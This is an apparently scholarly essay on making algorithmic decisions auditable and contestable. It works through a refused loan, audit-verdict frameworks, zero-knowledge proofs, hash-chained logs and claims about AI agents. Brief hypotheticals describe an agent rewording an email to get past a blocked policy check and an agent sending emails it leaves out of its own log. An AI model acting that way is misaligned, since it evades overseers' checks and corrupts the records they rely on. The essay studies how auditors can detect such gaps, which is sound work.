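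When a loan applicant needs an explanation, it has to be true, or she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. She usually can't verify it herself, and it seems safe to assume that lenders sometimes give false or careless reasons. Their decisions should therefore be auditable as well as explained.

### Public power must answer to the people it binds

An "algocracy" is a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making, because people must be able to take part in that process and understand it, and this reliance reduces the scope for both.

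Good results tempt governments to accept the threat but do not remove it. Danaher considers software that selects taxpayers for investigation. He argues that citizens need to know more than its general purpose of picking out likely evaders, because a state that respects them as equals must let them scrutinise the factors behind its use of force. They do not need to follow every line of code.

Such software can produce better decisions and may be less biased than officials, so Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should abandon it. But Danaher doubts that any single way of keeping people involved, such as human review, would be enough.

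Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that the public can lose control of a benefits law before it is applied to anyone, when programmers translate it into code. The programmers can change the law by mistake, and neither the legislature nor the public gets to comment on the change. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. The American constitutional principle of due process requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before it deprives them of something important. This protection then fails in practice, because the hearing concerns a rule that nobody can see. Citron's remedies include audit trails that record which rules the software applied in each case.

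Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. That may be true of software, but the officials who choose it and act on its output still have those duties. Volkov's first point is more useful, because critics who apply it have to name the right that opacity puts at risk.

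Danaher's argument doesn't apply to private lenders, because they don't make laws. Stewart gives other reasons to impose duties on private companies. Applicants depend on lenders and have few alternatives. American credit law already requires lenders to give reasons and handle disputes, so a duty to let people test decisions would extend an existing practice.

### Somebody has to be responsible

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

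Large organisations had a similar difficulty long before they used learning machines. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands". Many people handle a policy, and people leave before anyone discovers that their ideas did not work, so an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An outsider can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the proportionate approach the most morally defensible, but it also depends most on knowing who did what.

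Good audit records let a regulator distinguish the manager who set the pass mark at 30 from the officer who ignored a warning about the applicant's file. Without them, the regulator can blame only the company as a whole or whoever happened to be closest to the decision.

Perfect records wouldn't close the responsibility gap Matthias describes, because a log doesn't make a model predictable. But the model's makers and users can answer for choosing to put an unpredictable model in charge of loans, and an auditor can check whether they tested it, limited what it could decide and monitored what it did. This narrows the gap considerably, though it may not close it when everyone took reasonable care.

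### A log needs a reader with power

All four arguments require more than records. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum with the power to question and judge, and a log provides only some of the information that forum needs. The log does not show whether the pass mark is justified, and the forum can use it to answer only the questions its designers foresaw.

Flawless logs do not make a lender accountable if no outsider has the right to see them. Publishing the logs would not be enough either. Bovens argues that transparency does not amount to accountability, because information can be open to everybody without any particular forum examining it.

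Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, a milder condition than Kun's, and deliberately avoids the word "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can be very effective at getting people redress. Bovens's condition seems better for lending, where an applicant may care more about getting a decision corrected than about having the lender fined.

Facebook's civil rights audit shows that auditors can examine and criticise a company's decisions without being able to make it change them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts that Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 after pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In July 2020 the auditors published an 89-page report that sharply criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not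 all, and nobody could compel it to adopt them.

### Contestation

An applicant who knows why the lender refused her may still be unable to do anything about it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that American proposals favour. An explanation is one part of such a right. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a procedure in which the decision subject learns of the decision and of her right to contest it, receives an explanation, and can start a review. Somebody then carries out the review, which can change the result.

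Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest decisions in two ways. A contestation *rule* fixes details in advance, such as the deadlines for complaints and answers, while a contestation *standard* establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to others. A *procedural* right gives people a process, and a *substantive* right also gives them grounds on which to win, such as a right to have the lender reverse any refusal that relied on false data. If the applicant has only a procedural standard, the lender can design its own appeals process and refuse her again.

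The reviewer also has to be willing to look beyond the model's inputs. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which covers government systems, recommends that people be able to raise any factor relevant to the legal standard, even if the software doesn't use it. The loan applicant, for example, might have a signed contract for next year's deliveries but no place to enter it on the scoring form.

Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. A loan applicant may not know why the lender refused her. She may be unable to test the reason she was given, or may have nowhere to take her evidence. The appeal process may have no criteria for success, and a successful appeal may change nothing. Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on the first problem, opacity, and neglected the other four.

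To see where challenges fail in practice, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases in which they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of this difference, since lawyers take on cases they expect to win. Stewart also coded the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases can do that more easily, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case.

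In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to evidence but lost every time, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Six cases are a small sample, but they suggest that access to evidence does not help claimants when the court cannot rule in their favour.

### Are people any less opaque?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and co-authors suspect that people hold software to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and people often give sincere but false accounts of why they acted, yet society accepts officials' explanations in terms of their beliefs and aims. They argue that society should seek the same sort of explanation for software's decisions, rather than a full account of its inner workings.

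This is a good objection to demands for complete transparency, but it is weaker against the arguments above. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and begins with a case that involves no computer, Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns the charge against him.

Stewart gives three reasons for scrutinising algorithms more closely than people. Algorithms repeat the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their exact scores and thresholds make precise tests possible. The second reason is the weakest, because a loan officer who misunderstands her own motives will also misreport them under questioning. Scale is a better reason, because a model biased against one part of town harms everyone from there who applies, while an officer with the same prejudice harms only the people whose files reach her desk.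 The model is also easier to check, since the lender can run it again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an officer.

### Audits that produce only comfort

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and the organisation learns to produce whatever they examine. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". At the lender, for example, officers might have to pick a reason from a menu each time they accept a score. An auditor would then find a reason in every file, even if the officers had learned to pick the first one on the list.

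In AI, an inadequate audit can give false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws, which the German Marshall Fund calls *audit-washing*. It cites an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, courts ruled against Google several times, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Part of the problem was that such assessments measure a company against its own goals.

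As a remedy, the Fund wants every audit to specify its auditor, scope, purpose and standards. This would make audits easier to compare and would expose those with the least substance. It doesn't fully answer Power's objection, however, because a company can prepare for a published checklist more easily than for an inspector's unexpected questions. Auditors would do better to test the decisions themselves, for instance by taking a random sample of refused loan applications and working out what the lender should have done with each.

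Power's argument is still a warning against treating auditability as an end in itself. A bad audit can leave the applicant worse off than no audit, because the lender can cite it against her.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies also object that openness would let applicants game the score and competitors copy it. The harm from gaming depends on what the score measures. Vredenburgh distinguishes the causes of a good outcome from mere proxies for it. If low debts make people more likely to repay, applicants who reduce their debts to "game" the score become better borrowers. But if the lender rewards them for having an old bank account, they can keep one open without becoming any more likely to repay. Lenders therefore have the most reason to hide the proxies, even though outsiders have the strongest grounds for questioning them.

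Where the model is a trade secret, Stewart proposes *counterfactual interrogation rights*. The applicant could submit altered versions of her application and see whether the result changed, while the model stayed secret. She might find that one more year at her address would have got her the loan, and use that in an appeal. The model's secrecy would be imperfectly protected, since someone who submits enough altered applications can work out much of the scoring rule. In high-risk areas, Stewart would give access through licensed representatives, which would also allow a limit on the number of tests.

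### When records become surveillance

Auditability can support the autonomy of a person affected by a decision. It makes the reasons she relies on when planning more trustworthy, and it gives her evidence she can use to challenge the decision. But the records that protect her can also reduce the autonomy of anyone they describe.

Bovens traces the word "accountability" back to William I of England, who in 1085 required landholders to render a count of their possessions. The king was holding his subjects to account, whereas in the modern use authorities answer to citizens. A log can support either kind of accountability, depending on who reads it.

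An auditor needs to know whether a loan officer opened the file before accepting the score, so the system records each click and its time. A manager can use the same record to rank officers by speed or to question everyone who overrides the model. Vredenburgh notes that software on some work platforms already removes workers whose ratings fall below a set level. Bovens observes that people anticipate a forum's negative judgments and adjust their conduct. An officer who must defend every override but never an acceptance will learn to accept the score, and the log would then have weakened the independent judgment it was supposed to document.

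Auditing gives decision subjects and users reason to worry about their privacy. To make a refusal checkable, a lender must store the applicant's income, debts and missed payments for as long as she might contest it. To check for racial discrimination, an auditor must know or estimate applicants' race, which is sensitive information the lender may have had no other reason to collect. Danaher cites a European law that required telecoms companies to store customer data for up to two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as a serious interference with private life.

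Lenders can reduce the conflict by keeping records away from people who could misuse them. For example, an independent reviewer could see an officer's individual clicks while the officer's manager saw only totals for the branch. Cryptographic proofs of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe can let people check that the lender applied its rule without giving them all access to the applicant's data. Deleting records early also protects privacy, but it can harm an applicant who discovers three years later that the lender confused her with somebody else.

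## What records must contain before a decision can be checked

Whether an outsider can check the refused loan depends on what the lender recorded, when, and whether anyone else recorded the same events. Early work looked for ways to prove that an organisation had followed a fixed rule. Two papers from 2026 start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to the records needed for it. They deal mainly with AI agents (systems that act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files), but most of their results also apply to a lender.

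### Fixing the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues divide procedural regularity into four properties. The organisation must use the same rule for every decision. It must settle and record the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, so that nobody can design it to disadvantage a particular applicant. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the result. If the process involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

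The condition on chance matters in cases such as the American Diversity Visa lottery. An official who dislikes the result of a computerised draw can rerun the program until it gives one they prefer, and the published code would be consistent with every draw. A lender that sent a random tenth of its refusals to a second officer would likewise be open to the suspicion that it had rerun the selection.

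An ordinary log doesn't establish any of these properties, because people with access can rewrite it. Kroll and colleagues also warn that a program's output can depend on things nobody thinks of as inputs, such as the time of day or the version of some other software. To reproduce the score of 24, the lender would have to store those as well.

A commitment lets the lender prove that it settled its scoring rule in advance. It relies on a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. On 1 January, the lender adds a long random number to the file containing its rule and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. If a regulator asks in June, the lender hands over the file and the number, and the regulator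 recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, the lender had this rule in January. The random number keeps the rule secret until then, because without it a competitor could compute the fingerprints of thousands of plausible points tables until one matched.

A lender that publishes a commitment can still cheat. It could publish different fingerprints in different places and later reveal the rule behind whichever one suits it, so everyone needs to see the same fingerprint. It could also commit to one rule and score applicants with another, so somebody has to check that the committed rule gives 24 for this applicant. A regulator with permission to see the rule can check this by running it. Without such a regulator, the lender needs to provide a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives that score.

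### Proving a result without showing the rule

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) uses graph colouring, a puzzle similar to colouring a map, as one way to explain these proofs to lawyers. A prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a checker without revealing the colouring.

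The prover swaps the colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and seals each country's colour in its own envelope. The checker picks one border, and the prover opens the envelopes for the countries on either side. If the colours differ, they start again with a new swap and new envelopes. The checker learns nothing about the colouring, since each round reveals only two different colours in random order. But a prover without a valid colouring must have at least one border where the colours match. On a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching such a prover. After 1,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is below 1 in 20,000.

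In the digital version, commitments replace the envelopes. Computer scientists can translate a statement such as "the rule behind January's fingerprint gives this application 24 points" into a very large colouring puzzle that the lender can solve only if it knows such a rule, though practical systems use faster methods.

These proofs can take a lot of computation to produce. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one research team described proofs about the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and left larger models for later work. Many credit-scoring models are about that simple, so lenders could use such proofs more easily than most. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they did and prove that their conduct was consistent,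 while the public sees only aggregate statistics.

A failed check may show that someone broke the rules but not who. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) therefore defines a protocol as accountable only if it identifies every party whose deviation caused the violation. The paper presents an automated way to verify this or find attacks, and applies it to several protocols, including Kroll's.

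Even a successful proof doesn't show that the inputs were correct. If the lender gave the model last year's income figure, the lender could prove that the rule gives 24 for that figure, but the applicant's score would still be wrong.

### Reasons and human steps

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a broader requirement. Traceability there means being able to establish how and why people created a system, as well as how it worked. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) finds similar aims in older engineering documents, one of which defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". By that standard, the lender would need a record of who chose a pass mark of 30 and why. The paper observes that, in practice, organisations make do with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These can link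 the pass mark to the software release that introduced it without giving anyone's reason for choosing it.

Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability, under which records of human and technical steps should let people review both a single decision and the whole process. They don't specify exactly what the records must contain because that depends on the system, the field and the purpose. That is reasonable for a general framework, but a lender can't use it to tell whether its own records are sufficient.

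### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues give a more exact test. They write the verdict of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it. The last two terms are r, the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ, whatever protects the supporting record from alteration.

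For the refused loan, the verdict might be that the officer accepted a failing score (s) without opening the file (c), which violated the lender's review policy (ν). The officer was following a branch manager's instruction (r), and a signed log supports all of this (σ).

Each part of the verdict requires a different property of the records:

- *Action recoverability* means that the relevant actions appear in the record with enough detail to reconstruct them. A log that notes "model called" for every application covers every scoring but lets nobody reconstruct one. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions appear and how many of the necessary fields survive.
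- *Lifecycle coverage* concerns the phases around an action, including failed attempts and approvals. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got around the check.
- *Policy checkability* means that the record contains what an auditor needs to decide whether an action complied.
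- *Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can follow the chain from whoever carried out the action back to whoever started it.
- *Evidence integrity* has four levels: no protection, append-only storage, linked entries and signed entries. Signing a log later does not raise its level for the past, because somebody may have changed it before the signature.

The paper formally defines a system's run as auditable if measures of these properties reach thresholds chosen for that deployment. It gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so two auditors could apply the definition to the same log and disagree.

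The definition also covers only policies a machine can check. It includes "an officer opens the file before refusing" but not "an officer considers each applicant fairly."

### One missing field

If the lender's software logs every score and every refusal but not when officers open files, an auditor can't decide whether any case complies with the review policy, and a million more entries of the same kind would not help. Nian and colleagues prove this in general. Every policy has a set of fields that an auditor needs to decide it. If any of these fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy, the set is incomplete and the outcome is *undecidable*, which they treat as a third result alongside "comply" and "violate".

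They concede that the result isn't deep, since it follows almost directly from the definition. The definition is also too strict for policies with several conditions. If the lender must both open the file and decide within ten days, a refusal on day fifteen breaks the policy whether or not anyone opened the file. An auditor can avoid the problem by splitting the policy into two, one for each condition.

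The lender has to settle its policies before it designs its log, because nobody can later recover information that was never recorded.

### Making a claim auditable

Organisations usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a loan officer reviews every refusal". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
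2. the actions and the period covered
3. the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

All four must be in place before anyone reaches a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this requirement before an auditor opens any logs. Zhao and colleagues adapt the requirement from professional assurance work, where practitioners must ask whether they have suitable criteria and can get the evidence before they accept a job.

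An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action violated the policy. It is *supported* if the evidence shows both that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers only external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a *grant* before the agent sends each email. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server logs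 grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries.

The auditor's position depends on which evidence is available, and Zhao and colleagues work through five states:

- **State A.** The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step. The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails.
- **State B.** For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. Recipient and attachment match in all three logs. This email complied, but the claim about March still needs every other delivery matched to a grant.
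- **State C.** The agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window before another email, but the server's complete log holds no grant for it. The email violated P-7, and the March claim is contradicted.
- **State D.** The agent's entry for a third email names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving data. The email's status is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure but cannot report a violation, since the grant may have existed.
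- **State E.** The agent's log is signed and passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Until another record shows who sent it, the email's status is undecidable.

In State C, the user may well have wanted to send the email, but a click in the agent's own window shows only that the interface registered a click, and P-7 requires more. Even a valid grant wouldn't show what the person approving it understood.

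### Why support is harder than contradiction

Zhao and colleagues prove that certain records cannot support some claims. The proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log, and that it may leave out actions but never logs one it didn't take. They also assume that an independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those entries. If an independent writer records an approval from someone's account, the proofs assume that the account's holder gave it. A method of reaching verdicts is *sound* if, going only by the records it reads, it never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

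The central lemma compares two possible histories of March that left identical records. In one, every email had a grant. In the other, the agent also sent an email without a grant and left it out of its log. A method that reads only these records must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be false if the agent sent the extra email, and "contradicted" would be false if it didn't, so a sound method can only answer "undecidable".

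Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more offending email without changing any independent record the auditor reads. This is always so if the auditor reads only the agent's log. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict anyway. If it is true, imagine the same month with one unlogged offending email added. The records are unchanged and the claim is now false, so by the lemma the verdict is "undecidable". The auditor can never reach "supported".
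- **Authorisation.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email with its recipient and attachment, but no independent record shows this for one of the emails. Perhaps only the agent recorded the approval, or the server left out the recipient. The same records could then exist in a history where nobody approved that email with those details, so the claim again can't be supported.
- **Integrity without completeness.** An email that the agent never logged changes none of the entries it did log. The signatures on those entries remain valid, and so the coverage result still applies to a signed log.

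Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants for the relevant period contains none that covers it, the claim is false whatever other records are missing. State C contradicts the claim and State D does not, because only State C has a complete log of grants for that period.

The corollaries give only necessary conditions. For example, a second record of deliveries doesn't support the claim if the agent can send email without going through the gateway. The assumption that the agent never invents entries also makes the auditor's job easier, because a made-up entry for an email without a grant could make a true claim look false.

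Who counts as independent depends on whom the auditor is checking. In the email example, the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log, which is enough to check the team that runs the agent but not to satisfy an outsider who distrusts the whole firm. In the loan applicant's case, the audited party is the lender, so the second writer must be a party outside the lender's control that keeps its own record, not another of the lender's departments.

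The results also concern certainty, whereas financial auditors routinely give opinions based on samples and accept some risk of error. Zhao and colleagues do not consider sampling. Sampling would not be enough to support a claim that rests only on the agent's log, though, because a sample from that log can never include an email missing from it.

### A log of three entries

A *hash chain* links the entries of a log so that later changes become visible. The chain in Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, computes each entry's fingerprint from the event together with the previous entry's fingerprint. A fixed word stands in for the fingerprint before the first entry. For the refused loan, with invented and very short fingerprints, the log might look like this:

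| Event | Input to the hash function | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, model version 7 gives the application 24 points | fixed word + this event | 7c1e |
| 10:05, officer opens the file | 7c1e + this event | b93a |
| 10:06, officer lets the score stand | b93a + this event | 40d2 |

If a manager later changes the 24 to a 29, the first event no longer produces the fingerprint 7c1e. If the manager deletes the 10:05 entry, the 10:06 event's fingerprint no longer follows from the one before it. An auditor can find either change by recomputing the chain from the first event.

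A manager who controls the whole file can also recompute the chain after changing an entry, and the new chain will pass the check. Cutting off the last entry also leaves a valid chain of two. The chain alone therefore can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing it lets auditors do so. Somebody outside the lender has to hold a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the regulator received 40d2 that evening, the manager can no longer change any of the three entries unnoticed. The lender's own signature protects less, because the lender can sign the new version as well.

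Now suppose that at 10:04 the officer tried to override the score, the system blocked the attempt, and the software doesn't log failed overrides. The three entries are genuine, the chain is valid and the regulator's checkpoint matches, yet anyone reading the log would think the officer never objected. The chain protects the log's integrity (nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them) but not its completeness, which requires an entry for every relevant event. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a chain over an agent's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught them all.

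Entries can also go missing by accident. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, considers software that releases a decision first and stores the record a moment later. A crash in between leaves no record of a decision that has already taken effect. Beshane's prototype can hold the decision back until the computer has stored the record, and it issues a signed receipt showing whether it did so. On one Apple computer, waiting for storage raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 to about 240 requests a second. That slowdown could be a serious problem for a busy online service, but hardly for a lender.

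An applicant who kept such a receipt could demand the matching log entry, which gives her some protection if the lender later removes it. Beshane notes that even with signed and chained records, the signer could maintain two valid histories and show a different one to each auditor, unless the auditors compare them. Beshane adds that a signature does not prove that the model produced the score.

### Approvals and waivers over a system's life

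A log of one morning at the lender doesn't include decisions people made months earlier. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions it had, who had approved it for which customers, and whether anyone had made emergency changes. This information is often scattered across an organisation's development tools, configuration files and email threads.

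They propose a single trail covering the choice of a model, its training data, testing, release, monitoring and repair. The trail includes people's decisions alongside technical events. An *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a release to more customers. A *waiver* permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible, gives the reason and scope, and points to supporting documents. Shared identifiers for models, datasets and releases let an auditor find every entry about any one of them.

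The lender's risk committee might have waived the model's yearly accuracy test for three months because of a staff shortage. If the model scored the applicant in the fifth month, the waiver had expired, and a reviewer could learn this only from records that include waivers.

Several organisations may each hold part of the audit trail. A vendor that won't share its logs with the lender can publish signed references to particular entries, along with a few harmless details, so that an auditor can confirm that the two sets of records connect without seeing the rest of the logs.

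Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that such a trail is feasible, but did not test whether it helps auditors reach better verdicts. They acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events, not their causes. Nian and colleagues point out that it covers a model's lifecycle, but not what an agent does during a single run, such as retries and tool calls. The lender would need both kinds of record. An approval in the trail has the same weakness as the click in the agent's chat window, because it doesn't show that anyone read the test results first.

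### Shared principles and logging standards

An international group of researchers, companies and public bodies that met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. The group advises developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. It also advises organisations that use agents to protect the logs from tampering. The advice doesn't mention records written by anyone or anything other than the agent, so an organisation could follow all of it and have only its own agent's records as evidence.

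Zhao and colleagues report that in September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was at the final-draft stage. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Companies will probably consult both when meeting the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems can record events automatically.

Zhao and colleagues had no access to the text of either standard but examined other current drafts. They found that these drafts describe what systems should record but do not specify which records would settle a particular claim. One draft on managing the identities of AI agents lists seven fields as the minimum for an audit record. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. The missing-field result implies that a firm that recorded only this minimum could not show that a person had approved an email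 to a particular address. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future guidance require a named second writer for every class of consequential action and a routine comparison of the two records.

### What the lender would have to record

The lender could make its statement that "a loan officer reviews every refusal" auditable by specifying that a signed-in officer opened the applicant's file before each refusal issued in March, as version 3 of its review policy requires. If a complete record of file access shows that nobody opened this applicant's file, her case alone contradicts the more specific claim.

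To support the claim, an auditor would also need evidence that the list of refusals is complete. The credit bureau that supplies the lender's credit reports could provide some of that evidence by keeping its own record of each request. If the bureau counts 1,204 requests for March and the lender's log contains 1,200 applications, four requests need an explanation. They could be duplicates or refusals that the lender left out. The bureau's record would not cover applicants whom the lender refused without requesting a report.

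No entry would show whether the officer thought about the file after opening it. For the rest, the lender would have to record the following about the refused loan, with help from outsiders where possible:

| Question for the auditor | What the lender would record | Who outside the lender could hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied? | Model version, points table, pass mark, and a commitment published before the application arrived | The regulator, with a copy of the commitment |
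| What information did the model receive? | The application and credit report, with the source and date of each figure | The applicant and the credit bureau |
| What did the model produce? | The score of 24, the time, any warnings, and the software versions needed to reproduce the score | The regulator, with a checkpoint of the log |
| What did the officer do? | When the officer opened the file, any attempt to override, the final decision and the reason given | An outside company that runs the login or document system |
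| Who set the conditions? | Who approved the model and the pass mark of 30, their reasons, and any waivers with their expiry dates | The model's vendor, for its own tests and changes |
| What did the applicant learn? | The refusal letter, the reasons in it, and any appeal with its result | The applicant |
| Is anything missing? | Comparisons with outside records, and every period when logging failed | The credit bureau, with its own count of requests |

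## What an explanation of a decision can and cannot show

A lender with all these records could reproduce the score of 24, but the applicant would still want to know why it was so low. Most research on this question concerns *post-hoc* explanations, which software produces after a decision by running the model on other inputs and comparing the results. The lender can use these explanations with any model without revealing how it works. The two main kinds are counterfactual explanations and feature attributions. A language model can also write an account of its own reasoning, which may or may not be accurate.

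To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the lender's model uses only two figures:

score = 0.002 × income − 0.004 × debt

The applicant earns 30,000 a year and owes 9,000. Her income earns her 60 points and her debt costs her 36, which leaves 24.

### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The applicant would have scored 30 and passed with either 3,000 more income or 1,500 less debt.

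Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions. Software searches for the values closest to the applicant's data, by some chosen measure of distance, that would lead to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes only what the system treats as true, "which need not reflect reality". If 3,000 more income would have changed the decision, that is a fact about the formula and does not show that someone with 3,000 more is any more likely to repay.

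A decision usually has more than one counterfactual explanation. The applicant would also have reached 30 with 1,000 more income and 1,000 less debt. Raising income alone is therefore sufficient to change the decision but not necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) formally separates necessary from sufficient reasons and classifies nearly all existing methods for explaining single decisions as producing one type of sufficient reason.

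### How much each figure counted

*Feature attribution* divides a score among the facts that went into it. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

The method needs a baseline, such as the average applicant. If the average applicant earns 35,000 and owes 6,000, the baseline score is 46, and this applicant is 22 points below it. Replacing the average income with hers lowers the score by 10, to 36. Replacing the average debt with hers lowers it by another 12, to 24. Income therefore contributes −10 and debt −12.

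The order in which the two figures change makes no difference here. It would matter if the lender also deducted 4 points from anyone who earned under 32,000 and owed over 8,000. The applicant would then score 20, and whichever figure changed second would trigger the deduction. The Shapley method averages over both orders, so it assigns half the deduction to each figure, and the contributions become −12 and −14.

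For a model with n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others stay at their baseline values. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i. The contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

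An attribution shows why the applicant scored lower than the people at the baseline, while a counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan. Her debt lowers her score by 12 points relative to the baseline, but she needs only 6 more points to pass.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. American credit rules require lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that the official interpretation suggests comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed earn 27,000 and owe 6,000 on average, which gives them a score of 30. Against this baseline, the applicant's income contributes +6 and her debt −12. The lender could truthfully name low income as a reason for the refusal when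 comparing her with all applicants, but not when comparing her with those who only just passed.

### Changes the applicant can make

*Recourse* is a person's ability to get a better decision from the same model by changing things within her control. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents software that searches for the easiest set of changes that would reverse a decision, leaving out impossible ones such as becoming younger. If the software finds none, this proves that the person has no recourse under the assumptions about what she can change. The method works for linear models, which add up weighted features as the loan formula does.

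Even a model this simple can leave people without recourse. Someone who earns 14,000 and owes nothing scores 28. If she can't raise her income, she can't pass, because she has no debt to pay off.

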